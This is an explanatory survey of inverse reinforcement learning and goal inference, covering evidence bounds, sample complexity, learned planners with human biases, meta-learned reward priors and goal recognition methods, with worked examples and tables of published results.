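An observer who has thought of the right goal, and has the computing power to test it, still has to see enough behaviour to tell it from the alternatives. With two candidate goals, the amount follows from Bayes' rule. Each observation multiplies the odds between the goals by a ratio of likelihoods, so the logarithm of that ratio adds to the logarithm of the odds. Natural logarithms measure this evidence in *nats*. In the corridor with β = 1, a left step multiplies the odds for A by e² and so adds 2 nats, while a right step takes 2 nats away. An agent that wants A steps left with probability 0.881 and right with probability 0.119, so its average step adds

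0.881 × 2 − 0.119 × 2 ≈ 1.52 nats

For any true goal and any rival, the average evidence per observation is

D = Σ P(action | true goal) × ln[P(action | true goal) / P(action | rival)]

where the sum runs over the available actions. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is zero if both goals give every action the same probability, and positive otherwise.

The evidence first has to cancel the prior odds against the true goal, and then raise the odds to the level the observer wants. The number of observations needed is therefore roughly

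n ≈ [ln(prior odds against the true goal) + ln(target odds)] / D

To be 99% confident that the goal is A, the observer needs odds of 99 to 1. Starting from even odds, that takes ln 99, or about 4.6 nats of evidence, which is about three steps at 1.52 nats per step. If the prior probability of A is 1 in 100, the odds start at 99 to 1 against it, so the observer needs twice as much evidence, about 9.2 nats or six steps. The table also covers worse priors and a more erratic agent in a longer corridor, where the average step provides only 0.02 nats.

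| Prior probability of A | Steps to 99% confidence, β = 1 | Steps to 99% confidence, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 231 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 461 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 693 |
| 1 in a million | 12 | 924 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

The figures for β = 1 are slightly low because evidence arrives in fixed amounts of 2 nats. An observer with an even prior needs to see three more left steps than right steps to pass 99%, which takes 3.9 steps on average.

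A better prior reduces the evidence needed only logarithmically. Making the true goal a hundred times as probable reduces it by about 4.6 nats, whether the prior rises from one in a million to 1 in 10,000 or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. This saves three steps of observation if the agent is reliable and about 230 if it is erratic, so a good prior helps most when each observation carries little evidence. Raising D often helps more. Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 divides every entry in the table by about 76, a much larger reduction than any prior in the table gives.

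When D is zero, as it is between A and a goal C further along in the same direction, the formula gives no finite number of steps, and the observer's conclusion depends entirely on the prior. When D is close to zero, the number is finite but can be very large. If the penalty for each step in the corridor is 0.001 instead of 1, the average step provides about two millionths of a nat of evidence, and an observer with an even prior needs about 2.3 million steps.

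### From two goals to many

With a longer list of candidates, the observer has to rule out all the wrong ones. Learning theory has a standard bound for this, which is easiest to derive for an agent whose goal fully determines its actions. Suppose the observer sees the agent in n situations picked at random. Call a goal bad if it predicts the wrong action in more than a fraction ε of situations. A given bad goal predicts all n actions correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). If the list G contains |G| goals, the probability that any bad goal survives is at most |G| × e^(−εn). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

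n ≥ [ln |G| + ln(1/δ)] / ε

This has the same form as the corridor formula, with the logarithm of the number of goals in place of the prior odds, ln(1/δ) in place of the target odds, and ε in place of the evidence per observation. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a list of 800 goals requires 113 observations and a list of a million requires 185. The longer list needs less than two thirds more data, although exact inference over it would take 1,250 times as much computation.

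The observer can divide δ among the goals in proportion to their prior probabilities P(goal). This replaces ln |G| with ln[1/P(goal)], so the argument works even for an infinite list of goals. In this example, a goal with a prior of 1 in 10 requires 70 observations, however many other goals there are, and one with a prior of 1 in a billion requires 254.

The bound guarantees only that the surviving goals predict well in situations like those already seen. Two goals that predict the same actions both survive.

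### Estimating every reward that fits

Each reward can be any number in a range, so nobody can list all the reward functions. Theorists therefore ask how much data they need to get within a given distance of the right answer. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) took the right answer to be the feasible reward set of an optimal agent. The agent acts for H steps in an environment with S states and A actions. Its rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. The learner can pick any state, action and step, and sample the next state.

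The learner must produce a set of rewards that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is within ε of the true set. This means that every reward function in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε in every state, for every action and at every step. Metelli and colleagues prove that for any such method there is an environment in which it needs, on average, at least

(1/1024) × (H³SA / ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

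samples, provided that δ is at most 1/32, S at least 9, A at least 2 and H at least 12. They also prove that a simple method, which samples every combination of state, action and step equally often, needs at most a number of order

(H³SA / ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + S)

apart from logarithmic factors. If the environment responds in the same way at every step, H³ becomes H² in both formulas.

For 100 states, four actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 7 million samples. Including constants and logarithms, the simple method is guaranteed to work with about 3 trillion. The two bounds grow at the same rate, but the gap between them leaves the number of samples needed very uncertain. Both grow with the square of the number of states when there are many states. The estimate has to be right for every feasible reward, including odd ones that value each state differently, so the learner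 needs to know accurately where every action leads.

These main theorems treat the agent's policy as already known, so all the samples go towards learning the environment. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) showed that any method that estimates the feasible set must, in the worst case, observe the agent in all S states. This holds even under the strong assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of each state and action.

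Their proof uses an example like this one. An agent enters one of S rooms at random and presses a green or a red button. Green gives the same unknown reward θ in every room, and red gives none. If an optimal agent would press green everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it would press red in even one room, it must be indifferent between the buttons, so θ must be 0. A learner that has not seen one of the rooms can't tell whether θ must be 0 or can be anything from 0 to 1, even though θ is the only unknown in the reward.

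Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the feasible set is too strict a target. They replace it with a graded measure, which is how much reward the agent forgoes if a given reward function is the true one. Suppose someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward function that assigns 1 to the cake, 0 to the soup and 0.99 to the muffin is outside the feasible set, and so is one that assigns 0 to the muffin instead. But the person forgoes only 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second. In the button example, an agent that presses red in one room out of 1,000 forgoes an average of only 0.001 when θ is 1, so missing a room makes little difference.

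With this measure, the learner's task is to decide whether a proposed reward function is compatible enough with the behaviour. The number of samples it needs from the environment is then of order

(H⁵d / ε²) × (d + ln(1/δ))

which depends on the number of features d and not on the number of states. A driving task could have billions of states but only a dozen features that a driver might care about.

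The number of samples needed also depends on how the learner gets its data. A learner with only a fixed set of recordings can't collect more to fill the gaps. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) cites an upper bound for this case of order H⁴S²C\*/ε², where C\* grows as the recordings' coverage of the relevant behaviour gets worse. Adding imperfect demonstrators can shrink the feasible set, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani et al., 2024) shows that estimating the set then requires more samples than with a single optimal demonstrator.

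### Restrictions that make estimation harder

Assuming more about the reward does not always reduce the data needed. Metelli and colleagues describe three common restrictions on the reward under which a tiny error about the environment can produce a large error in the feasible set.

One built-in assumption is that rewards depend only on the state. Suppose an agent can pull a lever that opens the left room 50.1% of the time and the right room otherwise, or a second lever that opens each room half the time. It pulls the first. If only the rooms matter, it must like the left room at least as much as the right. A learner that estimates the 50.1% as 49.9% concludes the opposite. If the true rewards are 1 for the left room and −1 for the right, the nearest reward function the learner still considers possible gives both rooms 0, an error of 1. If rewards could also depend on the action, the learner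 could explain the choice by a very small reward for pulling the first lever, so it would still consider a reward function close to the true one possible.

The same thing can happen if the learner assumes that rewards stay the same over time, or that the agent's chosen action is always better than the others by some minimum amount. Under the latter assumption, a small error can leave the learner with no feasible reward.

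### Learning one reward instead of a set

Most users of IRL want a single reward function. Three recent papers give guarantees for this: *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025), and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025). Their assumptions and definitions of error differ.

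| Paper | Main assumptions | Error measured | How the error shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Maximum-entropy planner, known environment, reward a weighted sum of d known features | KL divergence between the agent's and the learner's behaviour, and squared error in the weights | In proportion to 1/n, for n demonstrations |
| Belomestny and colleagues | Maximum-entropy planner, one long recording, action values that vary smoothly with the state | Average squared distance from one conventional choice of reward | As a power of 1/N, for N recorded steps |
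| Lazzati and Metelli | Optimal, maximum-entropy or Boltzmann-rational planner, finitely many states | Largest error in the average of the compatible rewards | To zero after enough data for an optimal agent, otherwise as 1/√n |

Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank as 1/√n, so reducing the error tenfold required a hundred times as many demonstrations. Under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's assumptions, it requires about ten times as many. If the environment is deterministic and the assumed class contains the true reward, then by standard large-sample theory the average KL divergence between the agent and its imitator is about d/(2n) nats per demonstration. With ten features (d) and 100 demonstrations (n), this is 0.05 nats. By the corridor formula, an onlooker who knew both policies would need to watch about 92 complete runs to be 99% sure whether the agent or its imitator was acting.

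Their squared error in the weights gives more importance to mistakes that affect behaviour, and they assume that every change to the weights has some effect on behaviour. In the same deterministic setting, they prove that no method can improve on this rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. Given enough data, this holds even for a learner that knows in advance that the weights lie in a small region around a known point. Such knowledge therefore helps mainly at the start, whereas knowing which features matter helps throughout, because narrowing 100 features to the right ten divides the data needed by ten. This saving is proportional, unlike the logarithmic saving from a better prior over a list of goals.

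If the environment is partly random, the upper and lower bounds can differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any tractable method could then use as little data as possible.

Belomestny and colleagues allow far more flexible rewards. One term in their general bound grows with the size of the class of policies the learner considers, and takes the place of ln |G| when that class is continuous. Another term measures how badly the best policy in the class fits the agent, and shrinks as the class gets larger. The recording must also be longer if the agent takes a long time to move between different parts of its environment, because successive steps then give similar information.

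In the smooth case, the squared error shrinks as N^(−2k/(2k+m)), apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the number of dimensions of the state and k measures how smoothly the values of actions vary with it. A lower bound with the same exponent shows that no method can do much better. With k = 2, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data for m = 2 and about 3,200 times as much for m = 10. If the values are much smoother, with k = 10, the factor for m = 10 is again about 32, so an assumption about smoothness can offset a large increase in dimension.

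### Which reward does the learner converge to?

Potential shaping means that many rewards fit the same behaviour, so a learner needs a rule for choosing one as its target. More data can only bring it closer to that target. Among the rewards that fit, Belomestny and colleagues choose the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the agent visits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) lets the user choose a convention, for example that doing nothing always has a reward of zero. It then estimates the policy, solves an equation for the values of actions to recover the reward, and bounds the error from each of these two stages separately.

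A convention of this kind selects a single reward, but not necessarily the agent's own. As with any potential shaping, the choice matters if the environment or the discount factor changes. In the original environment, the log-probability of each action under a maximum-entropy agent's policy is already a compatible reward and is enough to compare policies.

Lazzati and Metelli look for a reward to use in new environments when the learner knows nothing about the agent's goals beyond what its behaviour shows. The usual prior in such cases, from Ramachandran and Amir, gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can make some policies more probable than others before the learner sees any behaviour. They replace it with a prior that gives equal weight to the policies, and then average all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

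In the states an optimal agent visits, the average reward, suitably scaled, is 1 for the agent's action and 0 for any other. This is the reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. For a maximum-entropy agent, the average reward is the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities. Trying to stay neutral about goals therefore leads to a reward that mostly describes the behaviour. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, after the effects of the arrow actions were reversed, the resulting policies tended to repeat the agent's old actions in the states it had visited.

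Such a reward can be easy to learn. If an optimal agent visits 50 states, and each has at least a 5% chance of appearing in any recording, 171 recordings are enough to find the average reward exactly with 99% confidence, because the learner needs to see the agent act only once in each state. For a maximum-entropy agent with 50 states, four actions and no action rarer than 5%, the guarantee for an error of 0.1 requires about 82 million recordings. Far fewer may be enough, but the learner has to estimate the probability of each action instead of just noting which one the agent takes.

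### Rewards that change rarely or have few parts

Behaviour is a more ambiguous guide to an agent's goals when those goals can change during a task. If a maximum-entropy agent's reward may differ at every step, the learner can choose any potential for each state at each step and still find rewards that reproduce the behaviour exactly. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study two assumptions that narrow the set of possible rewards.

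Shehab and colleagues make a sparsity assumption, that the reward changes only occasionally, so their learner looks for the explanation with the fewest changes. It starts from the end of the task and extends an interval backwards for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, then begins a new interval. They prove that this method finds the smallest possible number of changes and that its computation grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

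The test used a five-by-five grid with five actions, 50 steps and five changes of reward at random times. An agreement score of 1 means the learner found exactly the right intervals, while random guesses average 0.

| Recordings of the whole task | Changes found, out of 5 | Agreement with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
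| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact policy given | 5.0 | 1.00 |

Eight million recordings contain 400 million actions, a huge amount for a grid of 25 cells. The method needs so many because it estimates the action probabilities separately for each cell at each of the 50 steps. With 200,000 recordings, it has an average of about 8,000 observations per cell at each step. At the very high confidence level that Shehab and colleagues used, the estimated log-probability of an action that the agent takes a fifth of the time could then be off by about 0.14. The reward changed by random amounts of up to 0.1 at first and up to 0.4 later, so many of the changes were too small to detect. With eight million recordings, the margin of error falls to about 0.02. Sparsity made it possible to recover when the reward changed, but the method did not use it to share data between steps, which might have greatly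 reduced the number of observations needed.

With too little data, the learner found too few changes and never too many. This error is sensible because the learner keeps the simpler explanation until the evidence rules it out.

The rank assumption is that the reward at every step is a mixture of the same few features, though the learner does not know which features or how many. If each step's reward forms one column of a table, a few columns are enough to build all the others, so the table has low *rank*. Finding the lowest possible rank is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues minimise a standard substitute that is easier to compute. In their test, the true reward mixed two features, being at home and being at the water, with weights that drifted over time, and the method recovered both.

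They then used rewards learned from the exact policy to plan in two altered grids, one with new walls and one with cells that were hard to leave. The scores measure how well each resulting policy predicted an agent that planned with the true reward, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Source of the policy | New walls | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
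| Planning with the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copying the old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Planning with a reward that never changes | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Planning with a reward whose weights drift at random | −1.355 | −1.278 |

In the grid with new walls, the two earlier IRL methods (the last two rows) did worse than copying the old policy, so learning a reward helped only when the method's assumptions suited the task. The low-rank reward was close to the best possible in both grids. All the methods started from the exact policy, so these results show what the assumption makes recoverable but don't measure how much data it saves.

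### Goals written as programs

People can have goals that no short list of places or features covers, such as getting a ball into a basket with a bonus for breaking boxes on the way. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) represents such goals as small programs that score a record of what happened. A program can check whether something was true at any moment, whether it was true at the end, or whether several things happened in order, and it adds up the points for each.

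Participants played a game in which they launched a ball at a chosen angle and power among bins, portals, magnets and conveyor belts. They invented their own goals, described them in words, assigned points and recorded at least six attempts at each. The researchers collected 394 goals. A language model translated them into draft programs, which the researchers checked and corrected.

To infer a goal, Davidson and colleagues' method simulates all 36,000 combinations of angle and power and scores each one with the goal's program. It then shares some of the score between neighbouring shots, so that near misses get partial credit, and turns the scores into probabilities with a Boltzmann-like rule. Multiplying the probabilities of a participant's shots gives the likelihood of the goal. The test used 354 goals with enough usable data. For each one, the method had to pick the right goal out of two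 to eight that people had invented for the same level. Every candidate had the same prior probability.

The method did better than chance for every number of candidates and, with four candidates, on every version of every level, but it was still far from perfect. Its fit to held-out shots helps to explain why. Under random firing, each shot would have a log probability of −10.49, while the method gave held-out shots an average of −9.61. Each shot therefore provided, on average, about 0.9 nats of evidence for the true goal over random firing, or about 5.3 nats for six shots. The evidence between two goals for the same level could be much smaller, since one shot may score well on both. The method also assumed that people always tried for the best score, whereas some may have been demonstrating a range of outcomes.

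The experiment shows that a few demonstrations carry usable information about rich goals. But the true goal was always on a short list, so the experiment does not test whether a prior over programs reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Davidson and colleagues leave to future work a search through all possible programs, using priors learned from the goals people invented.

As a rough calculation, suppose a prior halved a program's probability for every extra bit of length. A 40-bit goal would then start with odds of about a trillion to one against it, or 27.7 nats, and reaching 99% confidence would take about 36 shots at 0.9 nats per shot. A prior that reflected what people usually invent, and in effect described the same goal in 10 bits, would reduce this to about 13 shots.

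### If the assumed class leaves out the truth

Most of these bounds hold only if the true goal and planner are among those the learner considers. When they are not, more data can make the learner more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the agent in the corridor is going to a shop four steps to its left, and the observer considers only A and B. By the time the agent reaches the shop, an observer who began with an even prior is usually close to certain that the goal is A, and its confidence has grown at the rate the formula predicts.

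Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee covers this case explicitly. One part of their bound on the KL divergence shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other part is the distance between the agent's policy and the closest policy that any reward in the assumed class could produce, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. The learner therefore approaches the best reward in its class, which may still describe the agent's goals poorly.

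Poor predictions can sometimes show that the learner's model class is wrong, but only if the class is too restrictive to fit every behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that any policy that takes every action with some probability is exactly what a maximum-entropy agent with some reward would do. A learner that allows every reward function can therefore fit a biased person's behaviour perfectly and still recover the wrong reward. Restricting the reward to a few features makes it possible for the data to contradict the assumed planner.

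A learner can also protect itself by considering more possibilities. If it adds a million equally likely goals to a list of one, it needs about 13.8 more nats of evidence, or nine more steps in the corridor at β = 1, as long as the agent's behaviour distinguishes the goals equally well. This favours Wilson's soft biases over strict ones, at least when the learner is limited by data rather than computation. Considering more possibilities does not help with alternatives that predict the same behaviour, such as an agent that wants B and has a β of −1.

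## Can the model of planning be learned from data?

A learner that does not know how people plan could try to infer both their way of planning and their goals from their behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their example is a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so the student could write it again.

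Rohin Shah later told the podcast host Filan (2020) that the plan had been to "just throw deep learning at the problem". Shah and colleagues still had to make some assumptions, because any reward function fits any behaviour when the planner is unknown. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want, so they also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

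### A neural network with planning built in

The learner needed a planner that it could adjust by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which makes many small changes that each reduce the error. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, had designed one. It imitates value iteration, whose rule for updating the value V of a state s is:

V_new(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_old(s′)]

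P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. On a grid, an agent can reach only nearby squares in one step, so the sum for each action covers a small patch of the map. It uses the same weights everywhere, which makes it the same calculation a convolutional network performs on an image. A value iteration network treats the rewards as an image and applies one set of weights for each action. It keeps the largest result at every square and feeds the new values back in for another round. Training sets the weights, so the network can learn to plan well or to plan with a distorted model of what its actions do.

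Tamar and colleagues trained networks to imitate shortest paths on random maps and tested them on new maps. On 28-by-28 grids, the value iteration network reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74% and 77% for two networks without built-in planning. Yet the better of those two was slightly more accurate at predicting single moves, with an error rate of 9% against 11% for the value iteration network. Tamar and colleagues explain that the value iteration network made its errors on less important parts of the path.

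Using the same weights in every round also meant the network needed less training data. On 16-by-16 grids, the standard version, which shares weights this way, succeeded 99.3% of the time with all the training data and 98.2% with a fifth of it. A version with separate weights for each round succeeded 95.6% and 91.9% of the time. According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), the network can plan in new grids without further training, provided that they look similar to the training grids and actions have similar local effects.

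### Learning from known rewards or from an optimal start

Shah and colleagues' network takes a map and its rewards as input and outputs the probability of each action in each square. Gradient descent can adjust the network alone, the rewards alone, or both at once.

The *known-rewards method* first trains the network on tasks where both the rewards and the behaviour are known. It then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards in the remaining tasks until the network's output matches the behaviour.

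The corridor example shows why known rewards help. An observer who thought β = 1 and β = −1 equally likely learned nothing about the goal from a walk to the left. Suppose the observer first sees an agent known to want A take three steps left. Each step is e² times as probable if β = 1 as if β = −1, so the odds in favour of β = 1 rise to e⁶, or about 403 to 1. If the agent keeps the same β, the observer can then become up to 99.75% sure of its goal in later walks.

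The *optimal-start method* doesn't require knowing any of the demonstrator's rewards. It simulates optimal agents in random tasks, trains a network to imitate them, and uses the network to make a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards. Then it adjusts the network and the rewards together. Because this training starts near optimal planning, it will probably settle on a planner close to optimal rather than one that minimises reward.

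Filan pointed out that the strength of this assumption depends on incidental choices, such as how long training runs. He suggested penalising the network for moving away from the optimal weights, and Shah agreed that this would be easier to control. Shah also acknowledged that "planning in the same way" has no precise definition, because a planner that follows a different rule on every map is still technically one planner. In practice, the assumption meant using a single network for all the tasks and relying on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules.

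### What the learned planners achieved

The tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards and the agent sometimes slipped sideways when it moved. Each of the 8,000 demonstrations was a complete policy for one grid, which contains far more information than a single path through it. The known-rewards method trained on 7,000 demonstrations with their rewards and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The optimal-start method inferred the rewards for all 8,000 and also used 7,000 simulated optimal policies.

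Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of demonstrator, each with and without Boltzmann noise in its choices. One was optimal, one planned only a short way ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would work, and one was underconfident. The other two discounted the future hyperbolically. One of them gave in to small rewards along the way, while the other foresaw the temptation and took a longer route to avoid it.

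For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same type of network to imitate simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents, then inferred the rewards with the network fixed. They scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns below show their results averaged over the six demonstrators of each type.

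| Planner used to infer the rewards | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network, learned without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
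| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learned planners did better on average than either fixed assumption. However, the optimal-start method did only about as well as assuming optimality when the demonstrators had no noise, and about as well as assuming Boltzmann rationality when they were noisy. It seems to have learned mainly whether the demonstrator was noisy, with little sign that it corrected for systematic biases.

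The known-rewards method did correct for one. It scored 98.5% and 98.8% with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, while the optimal-start method and both fixed assumptions stayed below 78%. Averaged over the other ten demonstrators, it did slightly worse than the optimal-start method, at 87.7% against 88.4%. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more. Shah and colleagues suggest that the known-rewards method did worse because its network did not start out near optimal, although most of the demonstrators were close to optimal.

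The scoring also made some biases harmless. Shah explained that a high score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A demonstrator who takes an odd route to that square but stays there still reveals where it is, so assuming optimality worked well when demonstrators were biased but not noisy.

### Predicting actions without finding the goal

Without the optimal start, training the network and the rewards together produced reward functions that scored only 2.6% of the maximum. A random reward function would score about the same, because the positive and negative rewards in these grids roughly balanced.

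Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how often each planner and its inferred rewards together predicted the demonstrator's actions. The results for the optimal demonstrator were:

| Planner used to infer the rewards | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
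| Network, assumes optimality | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, learned without the optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The exact planner recovered the best rewards but predicted actions least accurately, not much better than guessing among the five available actions. High accuracy is difficult for every method because several actions are often equally good, but that does not explain why the ranking of methods by prediction accuracy is almost the reverse of their ranking by reward recovery.

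When nothing constrains the network to plan sensibly, it can learn rewards that work only with that network. For example, it might give the agent's destination a large negative reward and learn to plan routes toward negative rewards. Its predictions would be right, but an optimal planner given the same rewards would avoid the destination. Moving the walls does not reveal the problem, because the network still plans routes toward negative rewards on the new map. Researchers usually test a model on new situations to guard against a misleading fit, but here that test would have led them to choose the method with the worst rewards.

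### What approximate planning costs

Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of a neural planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases. Their evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator, for which an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-rewards method and 86.2% for the optimal-start method in the paper's main text. The appendix lists the 86.2% under a variant of the optimal-start method that trains the network and the rewards in turn. It gives 88.5% for training them together, which the paper describes as the original method. With either figure, the exact planner's lead is about ten percentage points or more.

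The full results support this conclusion for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner averaged 95.8% on these six demonstrators, even though it ignored the biases that five of them had, and no learned planner averaged more than 87.0%. The result reverses with noise. For a demonstrator whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise, the exact planner earned 8.7% and both learned planners earned over 91%. Across all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, well below both learned planners.

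The network that assumed optimality scored almost the same as the exact planner on this demonstrator, at 8.5%, so the exact planner probably failed because it assumed too little noise. The study reports only one exact planner, so it does not show how well one with the right amount of noise would have done. Shah told Filan that an exact Boltzmann model would do better than the network trained to imitate one. The learned planners are therefore most useful when the observer does not know how noisy the demonstrator is.

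By 2020, Shah mostly agreed that Boltzmann rationality is a reasonable default, although he expected an algorithm that assumes it to need more data than one with a correct model of the person's biases, and to treat repeated errors as preferences. He was also "not at all convinced" that the 2019 work would matter for aligning very capable AI. He expected such systems to learn what people want mostly by other means, such as reading and asking questions.

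The study used no human data, and its demonstrators had the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues call this consistency a very strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task. They suggest learning a prior over planners from many tasks, as other researchers had already tried to do for goals.

### Learning which goals are likely

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the planner fixed as a maximum-entropy one and learned a prior over rewards from earlier tasks. In their method, a neural network turns images into rewards, and training looks for initial weights θ that a few demonstrations of a new task can easily improve. For each training task, it takes a step from θ that reduces the error L on a few demonstrations:

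φ = θ − α × (gradient of L at θ)

Here α is the size of the step and φ is the adjusted set of weights. The method then measures the error of φ on other demonstrations of the same task and changes θ to reduce this error, averaged over all the training tasks. The resulting θ acts as a prior by making reward functions within a few steps of it easier to learn. For simple linear models, this is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on θ, but Xu and colleagues call the equivalence a coarse approximation for deep networks.

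One test used maps with images from the game *StarCraft*. An agent had to reach one object, avoid two others and walk on dirt instead of grass where possible. After 1,000 training tasks, the method was given a few demonstrations of a new task on one map and had to infer a reward function that still worked after the objects had moved. It did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while a network that learned each task from scratch needed 20 or more to match it. The learned prior also helped with objects that had not appeared in training.

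A harder test used simulated houses seen from the agent's viewpoint. The agent had to go to a place or object, or pick something up and take it somewhere else. Training used 1,004 tasks, and each new task came with five demonstrations. The table shows how often planning with the inferred reward succeeded. The last row instead gives the success rate of a network that copied the demonstrated actions directly.

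| Method | Moving an object, familiar houses | Moving an object, new houses | Reaching a target, familiar houses | Reaching a target, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prior | 52.3% | 56.3% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Learning from scratch | 42.4% | 48.1% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary pre-training | 37.3% | 38.3% | 83.7% | 89.7% |
| Learned prior, no demonstrations | 6.0% | 4.3% | 35.3% | 34.6% |
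| Copying actions | 0.4% | 3.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% |

The prior helped most with moving objects, where five demonstrations leave more to infer. It did poorly without any demonstrations, so it had not memorised a goal that suited most tasks. Ordinary pre-training, which looks for the single reward function that best fits all the earlier tasks, did worse than starting from scratch. Experience with other goals therefore helped only when training prepared the network to adapt to a new one.

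The method needs fewer demonstrations of each new task, but someone has to collect the earlier tasks first. That effort is worthwhile if many similar tasks follow. The new tasks also came from the same family as the old ones, and the method assumes that every demonstrator is a maximum-entropy planner. If all the demonstrators shared a systematic bias, it would probably show up in the learned prior as something people want.

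### Learning one policy for each goal

If the possible goals are already known, an observer can recognise them without separating rewards from planning. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, collect demonstrations for each candidate goal and train one policy π_g to imitate how the agent pursues goal g, including its mistakes and habits. When a new, incomplete path arrives, the method compares the observed actions a_t with those that each policy would have taken in the same states s_t:

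score(g) = −(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖²

T is the number of observed actions, and the goal with the highest score wins. This requires no planning at the time of inference.

Elhadad and colleagues give the example of a person who may be walking to a grocery to the northeast or to work in the southeast. Two routes to the grocery are equally short, but this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer who knows this habit can infer that they are going to work, while an observer who assumes only that people take short routes learns little.

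One test compared GRAIL with GRAQL in a nine-by-nine grid with two goals. GRAQL learns how to reach each goal by trial and error and uses no information about the agent's habits. After 20% to 40% of the path, GRAIL identified the goal perfectly, while GRAQL did no better than chance. The test suited GRAIL, since the training and test paths shared the same habit and the first move revealed the goal.

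Other tests used agents that took shortest paths, or agents that wasted time turning around before every action. The table gives F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases. A perfect score is 1. The last two columns show two versions of GRAIL. One copies the demonstrated actions directly, and the other trains each policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

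| Agent | Candidate goals | Part of path seen | GRAQL | Direct copying | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Wasteful turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Wasteful turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest path | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

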